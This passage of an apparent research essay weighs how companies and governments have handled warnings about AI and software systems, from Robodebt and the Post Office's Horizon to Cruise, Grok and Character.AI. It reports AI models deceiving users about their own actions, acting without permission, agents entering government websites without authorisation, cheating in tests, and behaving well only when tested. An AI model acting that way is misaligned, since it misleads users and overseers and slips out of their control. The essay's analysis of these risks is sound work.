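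In both cases, the companies were worried that people would misuse an obedient model. That danger is easy to explain to managers and customers, and a company can reduce it by choosing its customers or blocking certain requests. A misaligned model would be dangerous even with trustworthy customers. These cases therefore show that companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but not that they would recognise misalignment or respond to it in the same way.

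#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant, because the company was worried about the model's own behaviour. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was more deceptive than the previous model and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

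OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release and would work on the safety of later models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

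After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised that deception would be enough to stop a launch, and in this case it was. Researchers raised a concern with people who could act on it, who cancelled a product that was nearly ready, the opposite of what happened at NASA and Boeing.

A week before the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. OpenAI might have made the same decision under less scrutiny, but at that time it had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

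#### Anthropic's threshold and its delays

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In a filing to US securities regulators on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what current models had done. Anthropic acted on a forecast, unlike the managers at Thiokol and Boeing who waited for proof of danger, but declaring the threshold met does not by itself slow anything down.

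Twenty days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two further decisions. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring.

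These decisions took staff away from other work. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders always punish caution.

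How much the delay matters depends on the measure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. The estimated median effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive is two to three days. Lifland, who was one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks this is slightly too low.

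The two figures are compatible. Anthropic might lose six weeks to its rivals, while the danger would arrive two to three days later, given that Anthropic's other research continues. Neither figure includes the value of the work Anthropic wanted the time for. If its staff use the six weeks to find a serious flaw in how they align models, the delay will have been worth far more than postponing the danger by three days.

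Lifland was more impressed by another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Under the same forecasting model, that would delay the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

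Amodei still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. The two disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right, delays of weeks or months could be enough, and companies might manage them voluntarily.

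Outsiders also can't easily check what a company has given up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to answer such questions in future.

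### Eight decisions

The table sets out the cases in which a company knew of a specific concern before it made its choice.

| Decision | Warning | Pressure from competitors | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Bard, March 2023 | Staff reported dangerous errors, and a risk review found it unready | Strong, after ChatGPT | Released as an experiment | Errors continued, and Google kept developing it |
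| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | None mentioned | Released | Restored the old version within about five days |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo advised against using an early version | General | Trained further, then released | No known blackmail in real use by June 2025 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Much better at hacking | General | Limited to selected organisations | Public release of a similar model about two months later |
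| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and unauthorised action | General | Cancelled | Released a successor after seven weeks |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Potential use in cyberattacks | General | Removed training data, then released | Still far better at hacking than its predecessor |
| Anthropic, new frontier models, autumn 2026 | Misuse filters below its own standard | Strong, according to Amodei | Paused general release | Pushed back some launches |
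| Anthropic, next model's training, November 2026 | Security and alignment below its new standard | Strong, according to Amodei | Delayed by at least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

In two of the eight company decisions, those on Bard and the GPT-4o update, the company released the product without first resolving the concern. Even if these decisions were a random sample, two out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, and the sample isn't random. Companies like to announce their caution, while the public hears about an ignored warning mainly when somebody leaks it or the product fails. Minor concerns that staff resolved quickly never become news. Three companies account for seven of the rows, and the developers that publish least are mostly missing.

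Leading companies have sometimes held back finished products despite competition, as when OpenAI cancelled one and Anthropic restricted another. But companies have not always acted on their own experts' doubts. The six more careful decisions are also the six most recent, which might reflect better procedures, stronger evidence of danger or the political pressure of 2026, but eight cases are too few to separate these explanations.

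Companies that held back a model and later released a similar one waited about two months or less. In each case the company had a remedy available, such as better filters or another round of training. If safe systems were as hard to build as Carlsmith's difficulty premise supposes, a careful company might have to wait for years while others sold their products. No AI company has yet had to decide whether to wait that long. The least careful developer also matters more to this question than the average one, and Gray Swan's results suggest that developers already differ a great deal in what they are willing to sell.

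## How companies and governments have responded to failures of AI systems in use

When a harmful system gets past its developer's checks, other people have to notice the harm and stop it. The table shows how long that took in seven cases. Harm counts as known once people inside the responsible organisations had good evidence of it, even if the public did not. None of these systems hid its behaviour or resisted a shutdown, so people caused all of the delays.

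| System | Harm known | First action | Binding rule or order | Did the harm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot | March 2016 | Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours | None | Yes |
| Cruise's robotaxis | 2 October 2023 | California suspended the permits on 24 October | The suspension, under existing rules | Yes |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2014 inside government, late 2016 in public | The government paused it in January 2017, then resumed | Court order, November 2019 | Yes, in November 2019 |
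| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2017 | The tax authority stopped scoring claims by nationality in 2018 | Court ruling, October 2019 | Mostly, from 2019 |
| Horizon, UK Post Office | 1999, among some of the supplier's staff | The Post Office stopped prosecuting in 2013 | Judgment in 2019, Act of Parliament in 2024 | The prosecutions did, but a later version is still in use |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | xAI restricted the image tool on 9 January 2026 | EU ban, 2 December 2026 | Partly |
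| Character.AI's chats with minors | October 2024 at the latest | The company added safety features that month | California law, January 2026 | Minors lost open-ended chats in November 2025 |

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and Robodebt used simple arithmetic. They are relevant because officials believed a computer's output over the people accused because of it, which could also happen with an AI system.

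### Tay and Cruise

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to chat with 18- to 24-year-olds. Users soon got it to post abuse, including Holocaust denial. Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*, and its head of research apologised. The company switched it on again by mistake a week later and quickly took it down. Tay ran on Microsoft's own computers, anyone could read its posts, and nobody depended on it, so stopping it did the company little harm beyond embarrassment.

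Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had much more to lose. On 10 August 2023, a California commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to run as many driverless taxis in San Francisco as they liked, anywhere and at any hour. City officials asked the commission to suspend its decision (San Francisco City Attorney, *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion*, 2023). The cars had been obstructing emergency crews, and the fire chief said that such incidents were increasing. The day after the city filed its request, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night (Transport Topics, *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*).

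On 2 October, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. The next morning, Cruise's staff left out the dragging when they described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Later that day they sent NHTSA the video, along with a written report that also omitted the dragging. They did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gave these details in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, where it also announced a $500,000 fine.

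The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full footage. The main reasons it gave in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV needed no new law because its existing rules allowed it to suspend permits immediately for an unreasonable risk. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country two days after the suspension and recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November.

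NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that investigators reviewed 2,759 reports of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Only five involved a Cruise car hitting a pedestrian, and the car took evasive action in all five. One horrifying, well-documented crash that the company then misreported led to much stronger action than months of complaints from the fire department.

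Cruise never returned to driverless taxi service, while Waymo kept operating throughout. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after more than $10 billion in operating losses, citing the cost of expanding and an increasingly competitive market, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. The regulator stopped the harm, but Cruise's robotaxi business might have survived if it had been profitable.

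Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a driver supervises, took much longer to correct. In 2017, after a fatal crash the year before, federal accident investigators recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on unsuitable roads. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy was a software update, so expense does not explain the delay. But a supervising driver can always be blamed for not paying attention, whereas Cruise's taxis had no driver. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because Teslas that had received it were still crashing.

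### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only a yearly figure from employers. The software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

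Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. Their yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they truthfully reported no earnings. They would have to disprove this, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier, or repay some of their benefits.

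Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 a government lawyer advised that debts calculated this way might not be lawful. That year the Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), which condenses the findings of a royal commission. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal doubts.

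By the end of 2016, the press was reporting many complaints about the scheme. The department paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry. Officials at another department, Social Services, at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with the false claim that the scheme had changed in response to the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The department then resumed the scheme, and the government used the report to defend it.

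Further warnings had little effect. A tribunal had already ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was legal, which the department paid for but never had finalised. In March 2019 the government's lawyers said that a woman challenging her debt in court had a good chance of winning. The department took another five months to request an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General advised on 24 September that the method was unlawful, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone.

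Compensating people for the robodebt scheme has taken longer than the scheme lasted. Starting in 2020, the government cancelled or refunded the debts, and its repayments and compensation will cost A$2.4 billion, according to RNZ (2025). A court approved a second settlement in June 2026, but people who choose an individual assessment will not start receiving payments until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

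### Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, and for several years the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Staff then applied a rule under which parents who had made a small mistake could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. The model helped choose which parents were checked, but officials and judges were responsible for the penalties.

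In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August. The authority did not follow Palmen's advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. By then journalists and two members of parliament had spent about two years uncovering the affair. The country's highest administrative court, which had long upheld the all-or-nothing rule, abandoned it in October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

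### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software sometimes made it look as though money was missing. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew this before the system went live, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025). Postmasters, who run branches under contract, began to complain almost at once. The Post Office made them pay for the imaginary losses and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

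Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon software. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, compares this with about 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years. The increase from roughly eight convictions a year to more than 50 should have made somebody ask why so many more postmasters appeared to be stealing. But anyone who trusted the software could assume that it was detecting thefts that had previously been missed.

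In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office stopped bringing these prosecutions that autumn, but it did not show the advice to the people it had already convicted, who learned of it in 2020. Meanwhile, more than 500 postmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, called its position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", as the Law Gazette reported.

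Most of the convictions stood for another four years. In January 2024 a television drama about the postmasters caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament passed a law quashing the convictions. Hyde argues in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026) that compensation has remained slow and adversarial. Reviews of about 100 further prosecutions brought by the Department for Work and Pensions were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

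Twenty-seven years after the first complaints, the Post Office still uses Fujitsu's Horizon software, in a version that dates from 2017. The inquiry's chair first assumed that this version was much more reliable than its predecessors, but has since written that the assumption may not be entirely justified. The Post Office has kept Horizon partly because its thousands of branches can't do without an accounting system while a replacement is built.

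### Why officials did not accept the evidence

In all three government scandals, the people reporting the fault were the people the authorities suspected of cheating. When a postmaster blamed the computer, it sounded much like an excuse for theft. Politicians had also taught officials to expect fraud. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that welfare fraud was minuscule, although ministers had for years suggested otherwise.

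Each victim saw only their own case and had no access to the data that would have revealed the pattern. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A postmaster could rebut the presumption only with records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. The UK government attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose that evidence, so the presumption seems to be only part of the problem.

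Some officials avoided learning about the scheme's problems. In early 2017 lawyers at the Department of Human Services could produce only weak arguments for averaging. The royal commission inferred that the chief lawyer did not recommend independent advice because she knew the department's leaders did not want it. The department also commissioned a report from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. The report was critical of the scheme and almost finished, but the department never took delivery of it.

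Other officials seem to have known the truth and hidden it, so better evidence would have done little to change their minds. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people over Robodebt and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the chief lawyer.

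Delay also made the mistake harder to admit and increased the amount the government had to pay back. When a new head of the department asked in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, an honest answer would have raised the question of why nobody had said in 2017 that it wasn't. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the royal commission thought that this put the chief lawyer in a difficult position, and that she assured her new superior, without a reasonable basis, that the law supported her department.

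The bodies meant to check the scheme depended on the departments for information. The Ombudsman gave considerable weight to a letter from the head of Social Services, who vouched for the scheme without checking whether it was lawful. An outside reviewer who relies on the organisation under review can therefore make matters worse, because a favourable report becomes another reason to ignore complaints.

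### Sexualised images

An app called DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, attracted wide attention in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, saying that the world was not ready for it. But people had already downloaded the software, and copies and imitations soon spread. The withdrawal was almost as quick as Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay but achieved far less, because Microsoft controlled the only copy of Tay.

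The problem reached a much larger audience in late December 2025, when users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited the tool on X to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. The company then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but Reuters reporters could still get such images weeks later.

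The images were public, and xAI could have turned the feature off in minutes, but its first response took more than a week and left the feature available to anyone who paid. xAI had less reason to hurry than Microsoft had with Tay, because many users wanted the images and most of the people in them were not using the tool.

The EU has since banned AI systems for making such images without consent, along with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban took effect on 2 December. That was less than a year after the Grok images but more than seven years after DeepNude. The ban lets European authorities act against companies, but it doesn't remove the copies of such software that people already have.

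### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many teenagers used it. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of the characters. His mother sued in October 2024, and the company announced new safety features the same day. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December, when it was facing a second lawsuit. It didn't stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations until November 2025, after more lawsuits and a federal inquiry.

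Character.AI took 13 months from the first lawsuit to remove minors' access to the feature at issue. Suicide usually has several causes, so a company can dispute its responsibility, as Cruise could not after the dragging. Teenagers were also an important part of Character.AI's audience, so a complete fix was expensive.

Character.AI, which Futurism noted was once valued by investors at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue and the new owner will receive adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. A company can therefore fail while its product stays on the market, because creditors can sell the product.

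### Withdrawing a popular model

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Some users complained that the change had disrupted their work, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within a week. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after two weeks' notice. The company said only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, which was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

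The protests delayed the retirement by six months. OpenAI had withdrawn the model for reasons other than danger, and it might have resisted the pressure if danger had been the reason. But after a family sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of a teenager who had confided in GPT-4o, OpenAI kept offering the model to adults who were attached to it. OpenAI had rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 within days of its release, when few people had come to rely on it, but by August GPT-4o had been available for 15 months.

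The protesters succeeded with only complaints and cancelled subscriptions. A system that businesses or hospitals depended on would probably have more powerful defenders, and removing it could do real harm.

### Whether rules followed incidents

The best-known American attempt to regulate advanced AI before a disaster was a California bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down completely, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. The shutdown requirement was relevant to the premise that misaligned AI would go uncorrected, though it did not cover copies outside a developer's control.

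Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Opponents, including OpenAI, had argued that it would drive companies out of California and weaken America's lead in AI. Newsom's veto message mentioned the state's leading position in the industry, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by cost and size. He thought it could miss dangerous small models and burden large ones used for harmless purposes. He also agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

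Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects whistleblowers, but it does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. No AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime, so legislators can act on a forecast, although here they settled for disclosure. Two weeks later, Newsom signed a companion chatbot law whose supporters included the mother of the boy in Florida. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

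The amendment that banned the undressing apps also postponed a large part of the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, most of these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The European Commission justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but it also presented the whole package as a way to make European business more competitive. The postponed duties cover systems that governments use to grant or reclaim welfare benefits, the subject of the Dutch scandal.

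The US federal government has been most explicit about competition. The Associated Press reported on 14 September 2026 that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into government websites, Trump announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told Reuters that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation. Trump's tone changed after the incident, but the incident may not have been the cause, since other things happened that autumn. A task force also places no obligations on companies.

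Specific rules therefore tended to follow specific and emotive harms, such as fake nudes and the deaths of teenagers. Broader rules about dangers that had not yet occurred were weakened or delayed. Competition was a stated reason for this in Washington and a secondary one in Brussels, while in California it was mainly opponents of the rules who cited it. But competition had little to do with the longest delays in the table. The tax authority and the welfare departments had no competitors, and prosecuting postmasters gave the Post Office no competitive advantage. Ending the AI race would remove one reason for slow correction, but reputation, money and fear of blame would remain.

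### Conditions for quick correction

Correction has come quickest when the harm was visible, people could attribute it to one system, and those able to stop that system had little to lose by doing so. Tay met all three conditions. Cruise met them from the regulator's point of view, since General Motors bore the cost of the suspension. With Autopilot and Character.AI, people could dispute the cause of the harm. Robodebt shows that having to admit a mistake can also discourage correction. The government was able to pause the scheme within weeks in January 2017, but ending it permanently meant conceding that it had taken money from people unlawfully.

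This pattern comes from a handful of well-known cases, and it would be easy to fit the conditions to them after the fact. These cases, too, were selected by outcome, so they can't show how often companies and governments fix obscure problems or never notice them. Some fixes come before any public harm. In October 2026, for example, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage. Grok fits the pattern poorly because it met all the conditions and xAI still responded slowly and incompletely. The conditions are not enough unless the company also wants to stop or a government can make it stop.

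Outsiders with legal powers ended the longest cases. Two Australian women challenged their debts in court, which forced the government to seek the legal opinion it had avoided. The postmasters' lawsuit brought out records that Fujitsu and the Post Office had not disclosed. In the Netherlands, members of parliament pressed ministers for documents until the case against the parents collapsed. Each effort could take several years because the harm, though cruel, did not weaken the courts and parliaments that eventually stopped it.

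## Whether the record carries over to advanced misaligned AI

Courts and parliaments took years to end Robodebt and the Post Office prosecutions, even though the software did nothing to hinder their efforts. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that might act much faster and resist attempts to stop them, so people who agree about the history can disagree about how much of it applies to advanced AI.

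### Finding a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor rank predictions by how well past cases fit them. Earlier coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. Greece's possible exit from the euro was harder to predict, since a forecaster could class it with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction from AI at the far end of the scale. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for it, because a forecaster can't learn from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

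The two premises about people are easier to match with past cases, especially the premise about deployment. Managers deciding whether to deploy an AI system face deadlines, rivals and ambiguous evidence, as managers in other industries do. Regulators, judges and engineers would handle correction, as they have in past cases, but they would be trying to stop an unfamiliar kind of system.

### AI as a normal technology

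Narayanan and Kapoor developed a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They expect that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They give no probabilities, so they can use past technologies as a guide without contradicting their earlier essay.

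Their evidence for slow adoption includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complicated models fail in ways that testers don't anticipate. For example, the medical records company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" were ones that doctors had already recognised.

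Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that races to cut safety differ between industries. In self-driving cars, Waymo, the careful company, leads the market, while Cruise lost its permits and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. They concede that social media went differently, because harms were hard to trace to particular products and regulators were slow to act.

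They argue that people would normally notice a system's misalignment before it mattered, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anybody let a similar system run a factory.

Part of this history supports the other side, however. Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to the bottom are extremely common, citing mines, meatpacking, garment factories, steamboats and early aviation, and that they ended once regulation made companies pay for poor safety. If that is right, reckless deployment is fairly normal in a new industry, and the outcome depends on whether it is corrected in time. Steamboats began regular passenger service in America in 1807, but Congress didn't pass an effective safety law until 1852, after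 decades of boiler explosions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could spread too quickly for regulators, but in 2025 they had seen no example of this in high-stakes uses. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

### The case that AI is different

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On adoption, the group mainly objects that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months in meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

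These figures show that people start using AI quickly, but not that they give it control, since a doctor can ignore a chatbot's second opinion. The group's argument is stronger when it focuses on AI companies, governments and armed forces, the few adopters that matter most. AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own products. If they use AI to speed up AI research, systems could become far more capable while hospitals are still deciding whether to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be wrong about the danger even if they are right about nearly the whole economy.

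Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares use past disasters differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare AI alignment to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers can't retrieve a probe to repair it after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and attackers search for the flaws that programmers missed. Skilled people have failed at all three, although they understood their machines much better than anyone understands modern AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that aligning superintelligent AI combines these difficulties and allows no second attempt.

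This is persuasive as a warning about how failures happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen. Plenty of probes have reached their destinations, and most reactors have run for decades without a serious accident. The claim that there is only one attempt also depends on how AI develops. If weaker systems fail first in similar ways, developers get some practice, and people who expect warning shots are relying on this.

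The AI Futures Project cites Covid-19 as a case where relying on the past misled people. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "base-raters", who noted that the world seldom changes very quickly, with "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of infections. The growthers were right. The group admits that it chose an example to suit its argument and that other scares came to nothing. It argues more modestly that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a technology were safe.

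Narayanan and Kapoor remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This applies here, since each side chooses precedents based on what it already expects AI to become. It is easier to make progress by examining particular differences between AI and earlier products and asking how each would change the historical rates.

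### Systems that hide their faults

In most cases in the historical record, people hid the faults. A misaligned AI system might hide its own faults by behaving well whenever it detected a test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a rare precedent for a product that behaved this way. Their software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, which regulators in the United States and Europe missed for years. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported much higher emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had pressed it for over a year. Realistic testing did eventually work, but it took an outside group to do it. Investigators could also question Volkswagen's engineers, who knew what they had built. If an AI system learned to deceive during training, there might be no one who knew about the deception for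 investigators to question.

Because of this difference, fewer faults would produce warnings, so people would release seriously faulty systems more often than they have in the past. It wouldn't necessarily change how often managers override the warnings they do receive. The historical rate is also too low for the correction premise. People would fail to correct faults more often than before, since they can't correct a fault until they notice it.

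Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can run a model thousands of times, vary the situation slightly, and examine its internal workings, while regulators can't do this with a dishonest executive. They also expect better AI to improve the detection of deception. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, holds that more depends on alignment research that has yet to succeed, and calls technical progress on it urgent. The cheating that AISI and Gray Swan found shows that tests can catch a lot of bad behaviour, but nobody knows how much they miss.

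### Harm that spreads by itself

A harmful drug reaches more people only if doctors keep prescribing it, but computer worms and viruses copy themselves, so the harm from delay grows much faster. If the number of copies doubles every week, there will be about a thousand times as many after ten weeks.

In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within about ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Engineers still contained the worm within days, because it followed a fixed program and did not adapt when they blocked it.

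Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, acknowledges that self-spreading malware completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when even teenagers could take major websites offline. Defenders recovered by improving software, paying people to report flaws and installing fixes sooner, and governments never had to restrict access to computers.

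The same essay concedes that, although slow adoption limits AI's economic effects, an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. A misaligned system that could copy itself wouldn't have to wait either, so the evidence from hospitals and insurers would be a poor guide to how fast it could spread.

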